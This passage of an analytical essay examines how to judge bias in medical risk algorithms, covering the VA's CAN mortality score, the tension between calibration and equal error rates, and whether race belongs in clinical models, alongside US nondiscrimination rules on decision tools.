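Parikh directs most of his monitoring advice at hospitals and health systems, but they have little control over how a vendor chose its label or training data. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, December 2023) contains the recommendations of an expert panel that two federal health agencies convened after an inquiry from Congress. The panel divided an algorithm's life into five phases: defining the problem, selecting data, developing and validating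 the algorithm, putting it into use, and monitoring it until someone updates or withdraws it. The cost algorithm's label was a mistake in the first phase, and the CAN score's drift is a problem in the last.

Under the panel's five principles, which apply throughout, those responsible should promote equity, make algorithms transparent and explainable, involve patients and communities, state the trade-offs between different kinds of fairness, and accept accountability for the results. Involving patients and communities goes beyond the remedies on Parikh's slide, which are all technical. The panel also wanted health systems, vendors and researchers to routinely compare outcomes between advantaged and marginalized groups, which the main results of the CAN study did not do. But the panel assigned many duties to several parties at once, which makes it easy for each to leave the work to the others.

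*Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (Ratwani, Sutton and Galarraga, 2024) proposed that health care facilities, AI developers and regulators share the responsibility. Involving all three makes practical sense because a developer can test a product on many populations before selling it, only the facility sees what happens to its own patients, and a regulator can compel both to act.

A May 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to "patient care decision support tools". Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the tools range from software to the flowcharts staff use for triage. The Salus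 Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that organizations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools. The duty therefore falls on hospitals and other users, even when a vendor built the algorithm.

The provision on decision tools remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The following June, HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the rest of the rule still applies. The notice's list of the parts struck down does not include the decision-tool provision.

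A change to another civil rights regulation may nevertheless weaken the rule on decision tools. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it did not repeal the rule on decision tools. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and biased algorithms rarely involve intent; the cost algorithm did not use race as an input. A hospital with a similar algorithm must still look for discrimination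 and try to reduce it, but it is unclear whether HHS would penalize an unintended racial disparity.

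## How can one tell whether a medical algorithm is unfair?

A hospital checking an algorithm for discrimination first has to choose what to measure, and Parikh's view on this has changed. In 2021 he and his colleagues judged the VA's CAN score mainly by its false-negative rates. In a 2024 review, he and several of the same colleagues argued that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness, and that equalizing them can harm patients of every race.

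### The CAN score and Black veterans

Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration Care Assessment Needs Risk*, examined 791,438 Black and 3,540,877 White veterans who had visited primary care in 2016. They took each veteran's last Care Assessment Needs score of that year, treated anyone at or above the 80th percentile as flagged, and checked who died in 2017. The score had failed to flag 35.3% of the Black veterans who died and 26.5% of the White veterans who died. The researchers concluded that the score underestimates Black veterans' risk of death relative to White veterans'.

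The score does not use race, so the team looked for indirect causes. Black veterans made up 18.3% of the group, and the formula might have fitted the White majority at their expense. The researchers retrained it with extra weight on Black veterans' records. The false-negative rates became 34.1% and 25.4%, which narrowed the gap from 8.8 percentage points to 8.7. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, the gap also remained when the team added interactions, which let a fact such as age count differently for each race, and when it built separate models for Black and White veterans.

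Age mattered more. The median age was 59 for Black veterans and 67 for White veterans. Among veterans with the same illnesses, 2.1% of Black and 3.6% of White veterans died, largely because young Black veterans had illnesses similar to those of older White veterans. When the researchers matched on age as well as illness, the figures were 2.9% and 3.0%.

The team suspected that social conditions explained the age pattern and called for data on those conditions. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023), which Parikh and Navathe co-wrote, suggests that age may partly stand in for "weathering", the damage that experiencing racism does to health. By then, the VA team was testing diagnostic codes for social problems, neighborhood statistics and outside datasets. The grant summary in NIH RePORTER's *Racial Bias in a VA Algorithm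 for High-Risk Veterans* also describes a plan to add race to the score and see how that would change the mix of veterans in VA programs.

The grant was due to end in January 2025. List and colleagues still described the racial analysis as "not yet published" in November 2023, and no full paper appears to have followed. The published evidence is therefore an abstract and some short project summaries.

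### Why unequal false-negative rates can mislead

Suppose a score estimates the risk of death for 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people, and a hospital flags anyone whose estimated risk is 20% or more.

| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| People at 30% risk | 200, of whom 60 die | 100, of whom 30 die |
| People at 5% risk | 800, of whom 40 die | 900, of whom 45 die |
| Deaths the score failed to flag | 40 of 100 (40%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
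| Survivors the score flagged | 140 of 900 (16%) | 70 of 925 (8%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the false-negative rate is much higher for younger people. Fewer of them are at high risk, so a larger share of their deaths occurs among the many people at low risk. To bring their rate down to 40%, the hospital would have to flag another 300 younger people at 5% risk, 285 of whom would survive. It would still not flag older people with the same risk.

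This conflict is a mathematical one. Let p be the share of a group who die, and V the share of flagged people who die. For each death it correctly flags, the score also flags (1 − V)/V survivors. It follows that:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − false-negative rate)

In the example, V is 30% in both groups, but p is 10% for older people and 7.5% for younger people. When V is the same but p differs, the groups cannot have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, unless the score is perfect or flags nobody who dies. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) credits Alexandra Chouldechova with a 2017 proof of this kind of incompatibility.

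The best-known dispute over whether an algorithm is unfair concerns COMPAS, a score that US judges use in bail decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts that the news organization ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Yet Black and White defendants with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested.

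The CAN result could have a similar explanation. Black veterans were younger and had lower scores on average (41.8 versus 52.2), so even a score that estimated everyone's risk correctly might miss a larger share of their deaths. Two of the team's findings support this. Black and White veterans of the same age with the same illnesses died at almost equal rates, whereas more of the Black veterans should have died if the score had overlooked some danger specific to them. The gap also remained when the team fitted a separate model to each race, even though a model fitted only to Black veterans should get their average risk about right.

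The abstract's figures therefore don't fully support its conclusion that the score underestimates Black veterans' risk. A more direct test, which the abstract does not report, would compare deaths among Black and White veterans with the same predicted risk, much as Obermeyer's team compared illness at the same score. The matched death rates could also hide errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too low for younger Black veterans and too high for older ones. Kolla and colleagues later found poor calibration among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, but they did not report calibration by race.

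Stephanie Teeple, Parikh's co-author on the JAMA article, found a similar pattern in another algorithm, which prompts palliative care consultations. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers et al., 2023) evaluated it on the records of 41,327 patients at three urban hospitals. The false-negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, with no consistent difference in calibration, but overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients. A critic could therefore cite the model as evidence of bias against either group, depending on the measure.

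Good calibration does not prove that a score is fair either, because a calibrated score can still give the same number to people with different risks. In the example, suppose 100 of the 900 younger people at 5% risk have unstable housing and a true risk of 25%, while the other 800 have a risk of 2.5%. Their average risk is still 5%, so the score is still calibrated. A score that included housing would flag those 100 people and cut the younger group's false-negative rate from 60% to 27%. This is a good reason to collect social data, as Parikh's team recommended, whatever the cause of the CAN gap. But the same data might also identify more high-risk people in the other group, so the gap between the groups might not shrink.

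### Judging an algorithm by its consequences

In the 2024 review, Coots and colleagues sort complaints about health algorithms into four kinds. Critics object that an algorithm uses race or leaves it out, that it recommends care to some groups more often than others, that its error rates differ between groups, or that its label is biased. Coots and colleagues say developers should fix label bias before comparing models. For the other three complaints, they argue that algorithms should be judged by their effect on patients. This consequentialist approach means choosing the algorithm whose decisions do the most good overall, after subtracting harms such as unnecessary tests.

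Its main example is lung cancer screening. A CT scan can find a tumor early, but a false alarm can lead to a painful biopsy or surgery. The recommended threshold is a 2% risk of lung cancer, and the review treats this as the point where expected benefits equal expected costs. Coots and colleagues used data from a large screening trial to work out which thresholds would equalize the groups:

| Group | Share above 2% risk | Threshold for equal screening rates | False-negative rate at 2% | Threshold for equal false-negative rates |
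|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | about 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

Equal screening rates would mean that a Black patient with a 2.4% risk lost a scan that was likely to help, while an Asian patient with a 1.3% risk got one that was likely to do more harm than good. Equal false-negative rates would also raise the threshold for Black patients, even though Black men have the highest lung cancer rate of any group of American men.

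This is a strong argument against setting different thresholds to make the error rates match, but a weaker one for ignoring the rates. The review mentions studies in which the national screening criteria, based on age and smoking history, missed a larger share of Black people with lung cancer than of White people. Those criteria do not estimate each person's risk, so the gap may well be a sign that they treated some high-risk Black smokers as low-risk. Unequal error rates can therefore be a reason to check the risk estimates.

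The review's other worked example is about whether a diabetes model should include race. Coots and colleagues trained two simple models on about 18,000 people in a national health survey. Both used age and body mass index, but only one also used race and ethnicity. The model without race and ethnicity was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. But at the recommended threshold of 1.5%, 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models, and including race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

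The gain was small partly because most of the people whose advice changed were close to the threshold. If screening breaks even at a risk of 1.5%, detecting one case is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Testing someone with a 2% risk then has an expected benefit of 1.33 times the cost, a net gain of 0.33 times the cost. For someone with a 15% risk, the net gain is 9 times the cost. Failing to test the first person loses only a twenty-seventh as much as failing to test the second, and both models would recommend testing the second.

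### Should race be an input?

In 2020, Darshali Vyas and colleagues made an influential case against race adjustment. According to The Incidental Economist's *Bias In, Bias Out*, they warned that adjusted estimates can lead doctors to test or treat patients differently by race. One example was a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than White women, which could steer them toward unnecessary surgery.

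Coots and colleagues reply that the lower estimates matched observed success rates, probably because race stood in for unrecorded factors such as income and access to care. The reply is incomplete if worse care caused some of the failures, because the calculator would then attribute the effects of that care to the patient. Researchers have since built a version that does not use race and has similar overall accuracy, but they did not report its accuracy for each group.

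In other cases, leaving race out makes the estimates wrong. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used data on 931,186 women to study a model that helps women decide how often to have mammograms and whether to have extra imaging. Among women screened annually, the model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women actually had, and 28% more than Asian women had. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model classed 75.3% as at intermediate or high risk, but the model without race classed only 47.5% as such. For Asian women, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

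A standard measure of how well the model ranked women by risk was nearly the same with race (0.682) as without it (0.677). A developer who checked only that measure might have concluded that the model didn't need race.

The breast cancer and diabetes results differ partly because the figures cover different groups. The 94% covers everyone, while the fall from 75.3% to 47.5% covers only Black women who developed advanced cancer. But race also changed far more classifications in the breast cancer model. Without it, the share of all Black women classed as at intermediate or high risk fell from 58.5% to 24.1%. Many of these women had been well above the cutoff of 0.38%. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the median predicted six-year risk fell from 0.58% to 0.37%.

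Kerlikowske and colleagues did not estimate the total benefit, so their result does not refute the review's method. About 8 in 10,000 Black women screened annually were diagnosed with advanced cancer within a year. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, including race would flag about 3,400 more of those 10,000 women, including about two more of the eight with advanced cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much extra screening helps those two women and how many of the others have false alarms or needless biopsies. Still, underestimating Black women's risk by 39% is a serious error, and the case for using race is much stronger here than in the diabetes model.

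Including race in a model can also compensate for incomplete records. Obermeyer, who led the cost study, examined this with Anna Zink and Emma Pierson in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024). If clinics record family history less completely for Black patients, a record with no family history of a disease is weaker evidence of low risk for them. A race-aware model can allow for this. In the study's data, the race-unaware model underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race raised their share of the half of participants ranked as higher-risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

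Better calibration does not always lead to better decisions, however. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models for 4,230 patients after surgery. Including race improved calibration for Black patients, but their estimated net benefit, as a percentage of the maximum possible, fell from 72.5% to 70.9%. It also fell for White patients, from 62.7% to 60.4%, and rose by one or two points for Hispanic and Asian patients. These differences are small enough that chance may explain them.

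Using race may also cause harms that none of these calculations include. Coots and colleagues mention stigma and the false belief that racial differences in health are biological, but they leave open how much weight these deserve. In the diabetes example, even a modest harm of this kind could outweigh a 0.2% gain.

### Who defines the benefit, and who gets scarce care?

A consequentialist has to put a value on each outcome, and people disagree about those values. Coots and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that stating one's values and estimating the results is feasible and useful in many important cases. People who skip the calculation still make a value judgment, since anyone who adopts the 1.5% diabetes threshold has already accepted that one detected case is worth about 67 tests.

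The choice of values can still reintroduce inequality. The review's diabetes calculation assumes that a test is the same burden for everyone. For the construction worker in Parikh's lecture, who cannot take time off, the burden might be twice as great, which would raise his break-even risk to 3%. A calculation that allowed for this would recommend fewer tests for people with inflexible jobs. Evening appointments would reduce the burden instead, but one would not find that option by comparing algorithms.

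Life-years gained, one of the review's examples of a benefit, has a similar problem. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and geography. A screening program that maximized life-years could therefore favor a White patient over a Black patient with the same cancer risk. Coots and colleagues themselves warn of this when discussing lung screening, and they class it as label bias.

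Sometimes the same estimate helps a patient in one setting and hurts them in another. Lung-function tests affect disability benefits, eligibility for surgery and jobs such as firefighting. List and colleagues note that race-specific equations may have disadvantaged some patients in disability claims, but also allowed treatments they might otherwise have been refused. Medical societies have moved toward an equation that averages across races. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) argue that this equation also contains hidden assumptions about social conditions. They found that the people revising such guidelines and researchers who study algorithmic fairness seldom cite each other.

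When care is scarce, giving more of it to one group leaves less for others. Suppose a program has 300 places for the older and younger people in the earlier example. If it takes everyone at 30% risk, it reaches 90 of the people who will die. Equalizing the false-negative rates would mean moving about 55 places from older people at 30% risk to younger people at 5% risk, and the program would then reach only about 76. Some people might accept that loss to make up for past neglect of a group. Coots and colleagues allow that policymakers may prefer some racial parity in kidney transplants, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. They ask that such choices be made openly instead of being built into a distorted estimate of risk.

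One example is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Older versions gave Black patients higher estimates than otherwise similar White patients, which could delay Black patients' referral for a transplant. Many hospitals responded by using the White estimate for everyone. According to the review, the older equations were largely accurate for Black patients, and the hospitals' change made those patients look sicker than they were and risked overtreatment. List and colleagues emphasize the opposite risk, that the older equations overestimated kidney function in some Black patients and delayed their care. Parikh and Navathe co-wrote both papers. The two claims are compatible because an equation can be accurate on average for a group but wrong for many of its members.

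In July 2022, the US transplant network prohibited race-based estimates in decisions about eligibility. It later required transplant programs to identify Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under the new equation and to apply for waiting-time credit on their behalf. The average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was about five years in 2021, so moving these candidates up the list can lengthen the wait for others.
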